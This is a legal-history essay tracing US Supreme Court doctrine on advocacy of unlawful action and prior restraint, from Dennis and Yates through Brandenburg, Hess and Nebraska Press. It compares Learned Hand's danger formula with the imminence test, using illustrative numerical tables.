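Frankfurter asked whether a legislature could reasonably find the postwar Party dangerous enough. His evidence of danger came from a Canadian inquiry of 1946, a membership count of 1947 and a spy case of 1950. But Congress had passed the Smith Act in 1940, so the legislators who wrote it could not have considered any of this evidence.

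Jackson's opinion contains the best objection any justice made to Hand's formula. He wanted to keep the clear and present danger test "unmodified" for cases like a hot-headed speech on a street corner or a few pamphlets. In those cases the court can look back, because by the time of trial the danger has either matured or never existed. In a case about a national party, judges would have to predict how well its propaganda would work, when its leaders would think it was time to act, how fast the government would decay, and whether a fascist movement might strike first. Their answers, he wrote, would reflect their "own political predilections and nothing more."

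Jackson concluded that because courts could not assess the danger, the government need not prove it. He relied on the law of conspiracy, under which an agreement to commit a crime is itself a crime, even if the conspirators never act and lack the power to succeed. On that basis, courts had upheld convictions for conspiring to monopolize a trade. Jackson reasoned that if Congress could punish people for teaching violent overthrow, it could punish them for agreeing to teach it. One could instead conclude that the government should not imprison people for a danger that no court can assess.

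The argument works only if Congress could punish the teaching, which was in dispute. Monopolizing a trade, by contrast, is unlawful however many people do it. Douglas answered that making a lawful speech unlawful "because two men conceive it" would expand conspiracy law to "appalling proportions."

Jackson also doubted that the convictions would achieve much. "Communism will not go to jail with these Communists," he wrote, and he noted in a footnote that the Nazis had taken power in Germany while under a court ruling that they were illegal. These doubts should have counted heavily for the defendants under Hand's formula, but Jackson wasn't using it.

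### The dissents

Black stressed that the defendants were charged only with agreeing to meet, talk and publish certain ideas later, not with attempting a revolution or even with saying or writing anything to bring one about. He called this charge a "virulent form of prior censorship." He admitted that free communication carries dangers, but he thought the founders had already weighed and accepted them, so judges should not weigh them again. He expected few people to protest the convictions, and hoped that a later Court would restore the First Amendment "in calmer times."

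Douglas accepted the danger test but argued that the government had not met it. The record showed only that the defendants had organized people to teach the doctrine in four books, by Marx and Engels, Lenin, Stalin and the Soviet Communist Party. The books were legal, and libraries could keep them. Because the Act required intent, teaching them was a crime only if the teacher believed in them.

Justice Douglas would have had "no doubts" if the defendants had been teaching sabotage, assassination, bomb-planting or street warfare. So even the justice most sceptical of the danger distinguished defending a doctrine from teaching methods. Brandeis's argument about having time to answer speech likewise applies to doctrine but not to instruction in methods.

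### Where the evidence of danger came from

Apart from Black, who thought the First Amendment settled the case, each justice who wrote an opinion had some view of the Communist threat, but very little of that view came from witnesses.

| Justice | What the government had to show | Facts relied on | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinson | Danger of an attempt, whenever the leaders thought the time was right | Party discipline; uprisings abroad; tense relations with Communist countries | Hand's summary of the trial, plus general knowledge |
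| Frankfurter | A reasonable basis for thinking that more recruits would endanger national security | 60,000 members in 1947; small secret units; spies in Canada and Britain | Some trial evidence, plus congressional testimony, an official report and a newspaper |
| Jackson | An agreement to teach violent overthrow | The Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 | Books and journal articles |
| Douglas | Immediate injury, likely to follow from the speech | The Party's failure in elections; FBI surveillance | General knowledge |

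Frankfurter was the most candid about what had not been proved. He said the verdict did not establish that the Party was large, well organized or ready to break the law on command, because the jury had not needed to find any of that. He relied partly on judicial notice, in which a court accepts a fact as common knowledge without proof. He also conceded that there were "no reliable data" tracing sabotage or espionage to the defendants. He put the Party's membership at 60,000, a figure from the director of the FBI, or about one American in 2,400.

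Vinson wrote that he agreed with the trial judge's finding of danger. That finding was a single sentence in the jury instructions, declaring as a matter of law that the danger was sufficient if the defendants had violated the Act. No court had decided the question after taking evidence on it. Vinson thought the judge's approach was proper because the danger test was a rule for judges to apply, and he noted that the Court had examined the record itself in *Schenck*. In *Dennis*, however, the Court had declined to review the record.

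The foreign evidence was also a poor guide to the danger in the United States. Jackson described how Czechoslovak Communists had joined the government, placed their people in charge of the police and then used the unions to take over transport and the press. Each step depended on a strength that the American Party didn't have. Douglas doubted that the Party could carry a single village in an election. He agreed that the strength of the Soviet Union was relevant, but thought that the position of these defendants and their followers in the United States mattered most. He wrote that the Court "might as well say" that their speech was illegal because the Red Army threatened world peace.

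Douglas's own confidence rested on general knowledge as well. He thought it "inconceivable" that the defendants would win a following, and was sure that in a war with Russia the FBI would pick up the Party's members overnight. But he argued that such sharp disagreement among judges proved the need for evidence. He said a court would want to know how many Communists there were and how far they had infiltrated the police, the armed services, the docks, power plants and munitions works. The trial record contained no evidence on any of this. His criticism of that gap holds even if he badly underestimated the Party.

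### The prosecutions and the retreat

After the decision, the government prosecuted the Party's second rank. According to Murphy, in *Yates v. United States 354 U.S. 298 (1957)*, the government won convictions in every case that came to trial between 1951 and 1956. In 1954 House Majority Leader Charles Halleck counted more than 100 Smith Act indictments and "sixty-some convictions," all of Communist leaders.

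Fourteen of those prosecuted were Party leaders in California, each sentenced to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed all fourteen convictions, partly on a technical ground. Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the Court, read the ban on organizing a revolutionary group as a ban on founding one. The Party had re-formed in 1945, so the three-year deadline for prosecution had passed before the 1951 indictment.

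The other, more important reason concerned the jury instructions. Both sides had asked the trial judge to tell the jury that the defendants must have urged people to act. He refused because he thought *Dennis* allowed punishment for any advocacy of overthrow if the speaker intended it to happen, "whether it is language of incitement or not." Harlan held that a conviction for advocacy under the Smith Act required proof that speakers had urged their listeners "to do something, now or in the future," not merely to believe in something. Under this reading, someone who taught that revolution was a moral necessity committed no crime, even if he hoped his students would one day rebel.

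The words "or in the future" matter as much as the rest. The defendants had proposed a jury instruction limited to calls for immediate action, but Harlan did not require it. He said that prosecutors need not prove advocacy of "present violent action," and that a judge could make clear to jurors that "incite" did not mean immediate. The Court therefore narrowed the kind of speech the statute covered without limiting when the advocated violence had to occur. It also largely avoided constitutional questions, because Harlan was interpreting a statute. In a footnote, he declined to consider whether the trial judge should have applied the clear and present danger test.

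He nevertheless gave a new account of *Dennis*, writing that in essence it let the government punish training for future violence when a group is large and cohesive enough and sufficiently inclined to act, and the circumstances reasonably justify fear that it will. This account takes some notice of probability but does not weigh the gravity of the harm against its improbability. Clark, who had not taken part in *Dennis* and was the only justice who would have upheld all the convictions, said with some reason that he had read the passage "over and over" and saw no resemblance to what Vinson had written.

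Harlan then reviewed about 14,000 pages of evidence and found only "a half dozen or so scattered incidents" in which anyone in the Party had arguably called for forcible action. Most of them had nothing to do with the defendants or were many years old. He ordered the acquittal of five defendants against whom the government had shown little more than Party office. The other nine could be retried because witnesses had described an underground group in Los Angeles and classes in San Francisco that might have prepared members for sabotage and street fighting. Black and Douglas would have acquitted all fourteen. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Yates v. United States* credits the decision with virtually ending the prosecution of American Communists.

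It did not quite end them, because the Smith Act also made it a crime to belong to a group that advocated violent overthrow, knowing its purposes. On June 5, 1961, the Court decided two cases under that clause. In *Scales v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of Junius Scales, a Party official, by five votes to four (EBSCO, *Scales v. United States*). Harlan, again writing for the majority, read the clause narrowly, requiring that a member be active, know of the Party's illegal advocacy and specifically intend to bring about violent overthrow "as speedily as circumstances would permit." Scales was sentenced to six years in prison, a year more than the Party's national leaders had received. President John F. Kennedy commuted the sentence after Scales had served 15 months (MTSU, *Scales v. United States*).

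In *Noto v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of John Noto, who had led the Communist Party in part of western New York. Informers testified that he had worked to place Communists in steel and automobile plants, and that he had once spoken of standing a nosy reporter against a wall and shooting him. Justice Harlan dismissed the threat as spite. He took the factory program more seriously and allowed that it might have been preparation for later sabotage, but found that nobody had yet urged any. The government needed substantial evidence of a call to violence "now or in the future," strong and widespread enough for a jury to attribute it to the Party as a whole. The Party had to be advocating violence already, even if the violence itself was to come later.

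These rulings brought the law closer to Hand's 1917 opinion in *Masses* than to his 1950 formula. Prosecutors now had to show what speakers had urged, with evidence about the particular defendant, which was much harder than describing the state of the world. But people who clearly urged a small group to take up arms in ten years' time could still have been convicted, and neither *Yates* nor *Noto* required a jury to find that the uprising was likely.

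### The forecast in hindsight

No Communist uprising came. It is tempting to treat this as proof that the danger was imaginary, but a single outcome says little about a small probability. Suppose an observer in 1948 thought two estimates equally plausible, a 1% chance of an attempted uprising over the following decade and a 20% chance. If the decade passes quietly, the lower estimate becomes more plausible, but only slightly:

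0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55%

The observer has moved from 50% to 55%. The convictions may also have helped prevent an uprising by removing leaders and frightening recruits. No uprising followed when the prosecutions declined after 1957, but the Party was much weaker by then, so this too is weak evidence.

The evidence from the government's own informers is more useful. One witness against Noto had joined the Party in 1943 at the FBI's request and stayed until 1953. Another had been an agent inside it since 1947. If local branches had been preparing to fight, these informers would probably have heard something, and prosecutors would have had good reason to use it. Instead, prosecutors offered mostly books, recruitment plans and angry remarks. The record in *Yates* was much the same, apart from the classes in San Francisco and the group in Los Angeles. But prosecutors in both cases thought abstract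 advocacy was enough to convict, so they may not have looked for stronger evidence, and ordinary informers might have missed a truly secret plan.

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, partly tested Hand's worry that the Party would strike when the country was at war. That year Noto spoke about the war at a regional Party conference. According to the agent, he blamed the United States for it and said that other wars might follow elsewhere. Asked whether that was all, the agent said yes. This is some evidence against the view that the Party was only waiting for a signal to strike. It doesn't settle what members would have done in a worse crisis, because Korea was far less serious than a war with the Soviet Union would have been and the Party was under heavy surveillance.

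The judges had better reason to worry about other dangers. War with the Soviet Union and espionage were both real possibilities, and decrypted Soviet cables that the American government released in 1995 confirmed that some American Communists had spied for Moscow. But the government could prosecute spies for spying, and the defendants in *Dennis* were in prison over the risk of a revolution. A violent attempt by some Communists during a world war was at most conceivable, and a successful overthrow was extremely unlikely. Douglas gave much of the reason for thinking so in his 1951 dissent. Hand's statement that he did not see how anyone could ask for a more probable danger looks badly mistaken.

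Even a much lower estimate of the probability might not have freed the defendants, since the formula sets no minimum probability. As of 1961, no majority of the Court had endorsed or rejected the formula.

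## Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969) and the requirement that harm be imminent

In the 1960s Clarence Brandenburg, who led a Ku Klux Klan group in Ohio, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on a farm. The reporter brought a cameraman, and a national network later broadcast parts of the film. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it showed twelve hooded figures, some with guns, burning a large wooden cross. Only they and the newsmen were there. Most of the words were inaudible, but viewers could make out scattered insults to Black people and, once, to Jews. Brandenburg then gave a short speech in Klan regalia. He said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing white people, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken." He also announced a march on Congress on July 4, "four hundred thousand strong."

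Ohio prosecuted Brandenburg under its criminal syndicalism law of 1919, which made it a crime to advocate violence as a means of political reform or to assemble with a group formed to teach such ideas. Twenty states and two territories had passed similar laws between 1917 and 1920, and the Court had upheld California's in *Whitney*. The prosecution relied on the films and on objects seen in them, including a pistol, a shotgun, a Bible and a red hood. The trial court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. Ohio's highest court dismissed his appeal because it saw no substantial constitutional question, a defensible view while *Whitney* stood.

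On June 9, 1969, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and overruled *Whitney* in a short unsigned opinion, without dissent. It held that a state may not forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking unless the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. A prosecutor has to prove that the speaker meant to bring about a crime, that the crime was to follow almost at once, and that it was likely to happen. Most courts and scholars take "directed to" to mean "intended to."

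The Court did not apply this test to the rally. It struck down the Ohio law because the law punished advocacy in general, and neither the indictment nor the jury instructions had narrowed it to incitement of imminent crime. Healy (2009), in *Brandenburg in a Time of Terror*, points out that Brandenburg had hardly advocated a crime at all, so the justices could have reversed his conviction on much narrower grounds. Instead they stated a general rule, which was stricter than Holmes's in *Abrams* because it requires the government to prove both intent and danger, while Holmes would have accepted either.

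### The test against Hand's formula

Hand's formula and the Brandenburg test deal with nearly the same factors, but the Court changed what each factor does.

| Factor | Hand's formula | Brandenburg test |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Not in the formula, though the Smith Act required it | Required |
| Probability | Any probability counts, in proportion to its size | The crime must be likely |
| Gravity | Multiplies the probability | Not considered |
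| Time | Matters only if delay makes the harm less likely | The crime must be imminent |
| Cost to free speech | A judge weighs it in each case | The rule settles it in advance |

Unlike Hand's factors, the parts of the Brandenburg test do not trade off against each other. If any one part is not met, the test protects the speaker, however strong the evidence on the others.

Suppose again that a restriction would do 50 units of harm to free speech and eliminate a danger. The Court has never put numbers on "likely" or "imminent," so suppose they mean a probability of at least 30% and a delay of no more than a few days. Suppose also that every speaker intends the threatened harm. The first six threats below illustrated Hand's formula, and the last three are new.

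| Threat | Probability | Gravity | When | P × G | Hand's formula | Brandenburg test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 1,000 | Next year | 100 | Restrict | Protect |
| Lower probability | 1% | 1,000 | Next year | 10 | Protect | Protect |
| Lower probability, greater gravity | 1% | 10,000 | Next year | 100 | Restrict | Protect |
| Tiny probability, enormous gravity | 1 in a million | 100 million | Next year | 100 | Restrict | Protect |
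| Starting case, much later | 10% | 1,000 | In 20 years | 100 | Restrict | Protect |
| Much later, with time for things to change | 3% | 1,000 | In 20 years | 30 | Protect | Protect |
| Almost certain, but a year off | 90% | 1,000 | Next year | 900 | Restrict | Protect |
| Riot tonight | 60% | 200 | Tonight | 120 | Restrict | Restrict |
| Scuffle tonight | 60% | 50 | Tonight | 30 | Protect | Restrict |

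All six original threats are now protected speech because each is both too unlikely and too far off. The almost certain attack is protected only because it is a year away. If every harm in the table were a million times as grave, Hand's formula would allow the government to restrict all nine speakers, but the Brandenburg column would not change.

The scuffle shows a problem with leaving the gravity of the harm out of the test. Neither Brandeis's approach nor Hand's formula would have allowed a state to punish speech that was about to cause a trivial harm, but the wording of the Brandenburg test covers any lawless action. Healy would restore Brandeis's limit for very minor offences. He gives the example of a law against jumping rope, which would not give a state a strong enough reason to punish people for urging others to jump.

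Leaving gravity out also removes an ambiguity in the older cases. Martha Field, who was Justice Abe Fortas's law clerk when he worked on *Brandenburg*, asks what the feared evil in *Schenck* was. It might have been one soldier refusing to serve, or the collapse of the whole war effort, which is much graver and much less likely. Vinson had a similar problem in *Dennis*, where he combined the chance of an attempted uprising with the gravity of a successful one. Under *Brandenburg* the harm is the crime that the speaker urges, and the government must show that this crime is likely. Describing what might follow from the crime does not help the government's case.

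Healy found no court that had said how likely a crime must be to count as "likely" under Brandenburg. He borrows the standard of probable cause, which police need to arrest someone. It would require a "substantial chance" or "fair probability" of crime, which is less than an even chance but well above a hunch.

### The drafts and the footnote

Fortas wrote the first draft, but the opinion is unsigned because he resigned from the Court, under pressure from President Richard Nixon, before its release. Chief Justice Earl Warren had insisted that clerks keep quiet about how the justices wrote opinions, and Field, who was a clerk then, did so for decades before giving her account in *Brandenburg v. Ohio and Its Relationship to Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten*. She writes that Fortas thought there had been no danger of violence at the farm, so the Court could have decided the case on its facts.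 But he wanted to send a clear message in a confusing area of law. He admired what Holmes and Brandeis had written about clear and present danger, mostly in dissent, and thought that majorities had consistently misapplied the test. He meant to revive it in a strict form.

Field also says that she and Fortas did not have Hand's *Masses* opinion in mind at all, although Gerald Gunther, Hand's biographer, had argued that *Brandenburg* derived from it. She thinks Hand's test made punishment depend on how speakers happen to express themselves. Her evidence about what Fortas intended is strong, but she accepts that it doesn't rule out indirect influence, and she can't speak for the justice who revised the draft.

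William Brennan revised the draft opinion, and accounts of his changes differ. Schwartz (1995), in *Justice Brennan and the Brandenburg Decision*, credits him with two crucial changes: removing an approving reference to the clear and present danger test, and rewording the governing rule to protect more speech. Field compared the drafts in the Library of Congress and found only two differences, a shortened description of the facts and the removal of the words "clear and present danger." The accounts would agree if deleting that phrase changed the rule. Field recalls that Fortas already wanted to require an imminent danger, so Brennan probably did not introduce the imminence requirement.

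Black and Douglas both joined the Court's opinion, but in their separate opinions they attacked a phrase that does not appear in it. Field's explanation is that they wrote before the phrase was deleted from the draft.

Black, who had hoped in his *Dennis* dissent that a later Court would restore the First Amendment, said that the clear and present danger doctrine should have no place in interpreting it. He joined on the understanding that the Court "simply cites" *Dennis* without endorsing the doctrine. Douglas, in a longer concurrence, said that *Dennis* had distorted the test "beyond recognition," but he also opposed a strict version, because judges had used the test against threats that were "often loud but always puny." He would have drawn the line between ideas and overt acts. Falsely shouting fire in a crowded theater was punishable, in his view, because such speech is inseparable from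 action. He also quoted Hand's later verdict on Holmes's invention of the phrase "clear and present danger," which was "for once Homer nodded," although Hand wanted judges to have more freedom to weigh harms and Douglas wanted them to have almost none.

The Court mentioned *Dennis* twice, both times strangely. It first cited the case as one of the later decisions that had "thoroughly discredited" *Whitney*, although *Dennis* had upheld the convictions of people who taught revolution. The citation is defensible on a narrow reading, because the cited page contains Chief Justice Vinson's remark that the Court had been moving toward the views of Holmes and Brandeis.

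In a footnote to the new rule, the Court wrote that it had upheld the Smith Act in *Dennis* on the theory that the Act "embodied such a principle," and that *Yates* had emphasized this. Neither claim is true if the principle includes imminence, which Vinson's opinion in *Dennis* and Harlan's in *Yates* had both declined to require. In *Scales*, eight years before *Brandenburg*, the Court had said that advocating future violence was as punishable as advocating immediate violence. Healy thinks that whoever wrote the footnote either had not read the two decisions or was not being candid about them. He also finds it odd that Harlan, who wrote *Yates* and *Scales*, joined the opinion without comment.

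Field reads "such a principle" more modestly, as the rule that a state may not punish mere advocacy. On that reading, the footnote is accurate about *Yates*, though not about *Dennis*. She suggests that Fortas insisted on the footnote because he knew the opinion would be unsigned and thought it unseemly for such an opinion to introduce a whole new approach. She thinks Brennan might have done better to cut the footnote than the phrase.

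### How soon is imminent?

The first test of the new rule came from an antiwar demonstration at Indiana University in May 1970. Between 100 and 150 people had blocked a street, and the sheriff and his deputies walked up the street to clear it. Gregory Hess, standing off the road as the sheriff passed, said loudly either "We'll take the fucking street later" or "We'll take the fucking street again." The sheriff arrested him for disorderly conduct. Indiana's courts found that he had intended to incite further lawless action and was likely to succeed.

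In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Hess's conviction. The majority said his words at best counselled moderation for the present and at worst advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time," which was not enough to convict him. Hess almost certainly meant later that day, so the case is often taken to mean that harm even a few hours away is not imminent. But the majority also relied on testimony that Hess was not addressing anyone in particular, and it stressed that the time was indefinite. Telling the same crowd to retake the street at six o'clock would be a harder case.

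Justice William Rehnquist, joined by two others, dissented. He objected not to the *Brandenburg* test but to the majority's replacing the trial court's view of the facts with its own, since a man shouting to a crowd that had just defied the police might well have been urging it to carry on. This is a fair point about appeals in general. It also shows how much the test's strictness depends on whether higher courts are willing to examine the evidence themselves, which the justices had declined to do in *Dennis*.

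The other case arose from a boycott of white merchants in Claiborne County, Mississippi, which Black residents began in 1966 to win demands such as desegregated schools and the hiring of Black policemen. Charles Evers, a field secretary of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), helped organize it. According to the local sheriff, he told an audience that people who broke the boycott would have their necks broken by their own people. In four incidents clearly connected to the boycott, people fired shots at two houses, threw a brick through a windshield and damaged a flower garden. The merchants sued, and a Mississippi judge awarded them seven years of lost earnings.

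In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside. The Court accepted that Evers's listeners might have understood him to be inviting violence. But the violence of 1966 had, with one possible exception, come "weeks or months" after his speech that April, and the trial judge had found no violence after his 1969 speeches. The Court added that a speaker whose words were likely to incite lawless action could be liable for unlawful conduct that followed "within a reasonable period." This sounds looser than the standard in *Hess*, and the Court did not say how long such a period was. As Healy notes, Evers's words also look more like threats than advocacy, so this may not have been the best case for applying the *Brandenburg* test.

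Under the two decisions, an indefinite "later" is too vague to count as imminent and weeks are probably too long, but the Court has not said whether a crime planned for tomorrow night is imminent. It had decided no further case under the test when Healy wrote in 2009. Lower courts have been less strict. In *People v. Rubin*, a California appeals court treated a crime five weeks away as imminent.

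Prosecutors can also avoid the test by charging threats, solicitation or conspiracy instead of advocacy, because lower courts don't apply it to those crimes. Omar Abdel Rahman, an Egyptian cleric, received a life sentence for his part in a plan for terrorist attacks in the United States in the early 1990s. The federal appeals court in New York held that the First Amendment does not protect an agreement to use force just because it is made in words. Healy accepts the principle but objects that much of the evidence was advocacy, including Abdel Rahman's statement that the bombings were a duty. The Communist leaders in *Dennis* would still have had a good defence under *Brandenburg*, because prosecutors accused them of conspiring to advocate force, not to use it.

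### Why nearness matters

Fortas and Brennan gave no reasons for requiring imminence. Healy tries to supply them by treating the test as strict scrutiny applied in advance to one kind of speech. Preventing crime is a compelling interest, but banning speech that is unlikely to lead to crime does little to serve it, which explains the likelihood requirement. Healy derives the imminence requirement from the rule that a law may restrict no more speech than necessary, and he describes three alternatives to a ban.

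When the harm is not imminent, the police can watch listeners, warn them, and arrest them for attempt or conspiracy once they begin to prepare. Other people, including the government, can answer the speaker. They can do this without hearing of the speech, since arguments against draft resistance, for instance, usually circulate long before anyone urges it. Listeners can also reconsider. Most people do not commit crimes lightly, and someone roused by a speech in the evening may feel differently in the morning. None of these safeguards is reliable, but neither is a ban on speech. If a speaker tells an angry crowd to storm city hall now, all three are nearly useless.

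Healy's other reason is that distant harms are harder to predict. A judge can estimate whether a crowd will storm city hall in the next five minutes by looking at the crowd, the speaker and the number of police. Over five hours, the listeners may get bored, or a thunderstorm may send them home. If the harm is a year away, the judge is guessing, and is likely to overestimate the danger because people who advocate crime are rarely sympathetic.

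Healy derives an estimate of several days from this. The police need a day or more to learn of a speech, judge whether it is serious and send officers. Opponents need about as long to prepare a reply and reach the audience, and a few nights' sleep usually calms people down. The estimate rests on common sense, not on data about how quickly these things happen. It also lets the government punish more speech than the strictest reading of *Hess* would, under which a crime planned for the same afternoon might be too far off.

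Wells (2019), in *Assumptions About “Terrorism” and the Brandenburg Incitement Test*, defends the imminence requirement on historical grounds. During the First World War the government indicted about 2,000 people under the Espionage and Sedition Acts and convicted nearly half, mostly for criticizing the war and with little evidence of danger. Respectable supporters of the war could criticize the government temperately, while socialists and labor radicals went to prison. Some scholars would now relax the requirement for advocates of terrorism. Wells replies that officials also claimed to face a unique danger in each earlier crisis, and that "terrorism" is vague enough for them to apply to whichever groups they dislike.

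### Hand's objection to the rule

Hand would have found all this unsatisfactory, because in his Second Circuit opinion he refused to discount a harm merely for being further off. The almost certain attack in the table is the kind of case he had in mind, and under *Brandenburg* a speaker may urge it for most of a year without being punished.

Healy's argument answers part of this. A rule that protects the speaker today doesn't treat future victims as less important if the police or the speaker's opponents can protect them in the meantime. Whether they can depends on the case, and the graver the harm, the better the alternatives have to be. Take a harm with a 10% chance of happening if the government does nothing, and a cost to speech of 50 units. For Hand's formula to favor protecting the speech, the alternatives must prevent more than:

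- half of such harms, if the gravity is 1,000 units (10% × 1,000 = 100, and half of that is 50);
- 95% of them, if the gravity is 10,000;
- 99.95% of them, if the gravity is 1 million.

Police work and public debate might well stop half of all planned riots, but nobody could promise that they would stop 99.95% of anything. These alternatives to suppressing speech therefore justify the imminence rule fairly well for ordinary crimes but much less well for very grave ones, which is why Healy makes an exception for extraordinary harms.

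The rest of the defence of the imminence requirement is that judges may overstate distant political dangers. If they do so tenfold, a threat that looks like 100 units is really 10, and a judge who applies Hand's formula correctly to the inflated figure will restrict speech that the formula protects. Hand had conceded that guesses become less reliable the further ahead one looks. If the errors are mostly overestimates, as they were in 1918 and 1948, a rule that forbids judges to rely on distant forecasts can do better by his own standard than a judge who tries to make them. Field defends a test that she concedes may be extreme on the similar ground that people tend to overreact in dangerous times. But the rule will sometimes protect a speaker whose distant threat is real. The record suggests that this has been the rarer mistake for political advocacy, though it could still be the worse one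 if the harm were large enough.

Hand also argued that disciplined conspirators would wait until the country was weakest. The Court did not discuss this argument, but it quoted a sentence from *Noto* that distinguishes abstract teaching from "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action." Harlan, who wrote that sentence, had not required the violence to be near. A prosecutor could argue that training a group to fight remains punishable however long the group means to wait. A defendant could answer that the test the Court had just announced makes no such exception. If the prosecutor is right, Hand's argument has much less force against the imminence rule, because the government can act against preparation and has to tolerate only persuasion.

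### Is Dennis still law?

The Court has never expressly overruled *Dennis*. In *Brandenburg* it overruled only *Whitney*. It claimed that *Dennis* had rested on the new principle, and so left the Smith Act in force, but only for cases that satisfy the new test. Healy reports that the scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover raised the possibility that *Dennis* could return. They noted that *Brandenburg* did not involve a war effort, so government lawyers might argue that it applies only in peacetime.

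Healy thinks this would be wrong, and his reasons are good. The results of the two cases can't be reconciled. In *Dennis*, nobody proved that the Communist leaders had urged an uprising within days or even within a year, or that one was likely. Only four justices signed Vinson's opinion, whereas *Brandenburg* was unanimous and the Court later relied on it in *Hess* and *Claiborne Hardware*. *Hess* concerned a protest against an ongoing war, and the majority made no allowance for that. Healy calls *Dennis* "a remnant of abandoned doctrine," using the Court's phrase for precedents that later law has left behind. The National Constitution Center describes *Brandenburg* as good law today.

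In practice, then, Hand's formula no longer applies to advocacy of lawbreaking, but the Court did use it in a different kind of case in 1976, to judge an order that stopped newspapers from reporting on a murder case.

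## Orders against publication: Nebraska Press (1976) and The Progressive (1979)

The Brandenburg test applies to people who urge others to commit crimes, so it doesn't help a judge decide whether a newspaper may print a murder suspect's confession or a magazine may describe how a weapon works. In the 1970s, officials went to court to stop both kinds of publication in advance, and judges again had to decide how much the gravity of a harm should count.

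### The Pentagon Papers and near-certain harm

Courts had long treated a prior restraint as worse than a punishment after publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close "scandalous" newspapers. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed a few exceptions. The best known is that a government at war could stop the press from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

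Forty years later the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam, known as the Pentagon Papers. The U.S. Supreme Court heard argument on June 26, 1971, and ruled for the newspapers four days later, six to three. In a three-paragraph unsigned opinion, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Court cited the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints and concluded that the government had not overcome it.

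The six justices in the majority each wrote separately. Black and Douglas would never have allowed such an order. Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea, and he objected that the government had claimed only that publication "could" or "might" do harm. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, asked whether disclosure would "surely" result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. Both voted for the newspapers, although Stewart was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret and White was confident that their release would do substantial damage.

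Brennan and Stewart in effect required a probability of harm close to 100%, and required the harm to be imminent. A judge applying Hand's formula could have blocked publication over a 10% chance of a bad enough military disaster.

Two of the opinions left open the possibility that a court could block publication in another case. White emphasized that Congress had passed no law authorizing such an order. Brennan left undecided whether modern weapons might justify suppressing, even in peacetime, information that "would set in motion a nuclear holocaust."

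### A murder trial in Nebraska

On October 18, 1975, police found six members of the Kellie family murdered in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people. The next morning they arrested Erwin Charles Simants. The prosecutor and Simants's lawyer asked for limits on news coverage, and a county judge granted them without hearing evidence or a lawyer for the press. A state trial judge, Hugh Stuart, then issued his own order, finding a "clear and present danger" that publicity "could impinge" on the right to a fair trial. Nebraska's highest court narrowed this to a ban on reporting confessions to the police, admissions to anyone except reporters, and other facts "strongly implicative" of Simants. The ban lasted until the trial court chose a jury in January 1976.

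In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), all nine justices voted to reverse. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a five-justice majority, quoted Hand's formula in full and set out to apply it, without mentioning *Brandenburg*. This was the first time a majority of the Court had used the formula, which had won only four votes in *Dennis*.

To apply the formula, Burger examined the likely amount and kind of coverage, whether other measures could offset it, and how well an order would work. The amount of coverage affects the probability of harm. The other two questions concern whether an order is "necessary to avoid the danger," a requirement that Hand had written into his formula but hardly applied.

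Burger thought Judge Stuart was right to expect intense publicity and could reasonably believe that it might affect jurors. But any conclusion about how much it would affect them was speculative, since it depended on "factors unknown and unknowable." The Court had earlier set aside the verdict in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), where the trial court excused 268 of 430 potential jurors because they had fixed opinions about the defendant's guilt, and 8 of the 12 who served thought him guilty beforehand. In other cases it had found trials fair despite heavy coverage, and Burger described the unfair ones as relatively rare. The justices therefore had some evidence of how often publicity made trials unfair, whereas nobody had such evidence about the chance of a Communist revolution in the United States.

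Burger then considered the alternatives: a judge could move the trial, postpone it, question potential jurors closely, instruct jurors firmly, isolate them once chosen, or limit what lawyers, police and witnesses told reporters. Nebraska law allowed a move only to neighboring counties, which had seen much the same coverage. Burger wrote that such laws must sometimes give way to the Constitution, and that Lincoln County and its neighbors had a combined population of more than 80,000. The Nebraska courts had not found that these measures would fail, and the record contained no evidence that they would.

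He also doubted that the order would work. A state court has little power over publishers elsewhere, and Nebraska's highest court had admitted that the newspapers could have ignored the order if they had not joined the case to fight it. Judges can't easily predict which facts will prejudice jurors. In a town of 850 people, rumors would spread by word of mouth and might do more harm than accurate reporting.

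Some invented figures show how much these questions can change the result. Suppose an unfair trial is a harm of 1,000 units, heavy coverage with no safeguards gives Simants a 30% chance of one, and the order does 50 units of harm to free speech. The expected harm from the coverage is 300 units, so a judge who considers only these figures will issue the order. Now suppose moving the trial and questioning jurors would cut the chance to 6%, and adding the order would cut it only to 4.5%, because the order can't stop gossip. The order then prevents 1.5% × 1,000 = 15 units of harm, less than the 50 it does to free speech.

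The order was also defective because it covered testimony given at a public hearing, which the press is always free to report, and because the phrase "strongly implicative" was too vague. But Burger's main conclusion was that nobody had shown the probability of an unfair trial with "the degree of certainty our cases on prior restraint require," though he had few doubts about the gravity of that harm.

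Burger began with Hand's formula, which requires no particular degree of certainty, and ended with a standard nearer to the Pentagon Papers opinions, although he did not say how certain the harm must be. He did not rule out an order against publication in another case.

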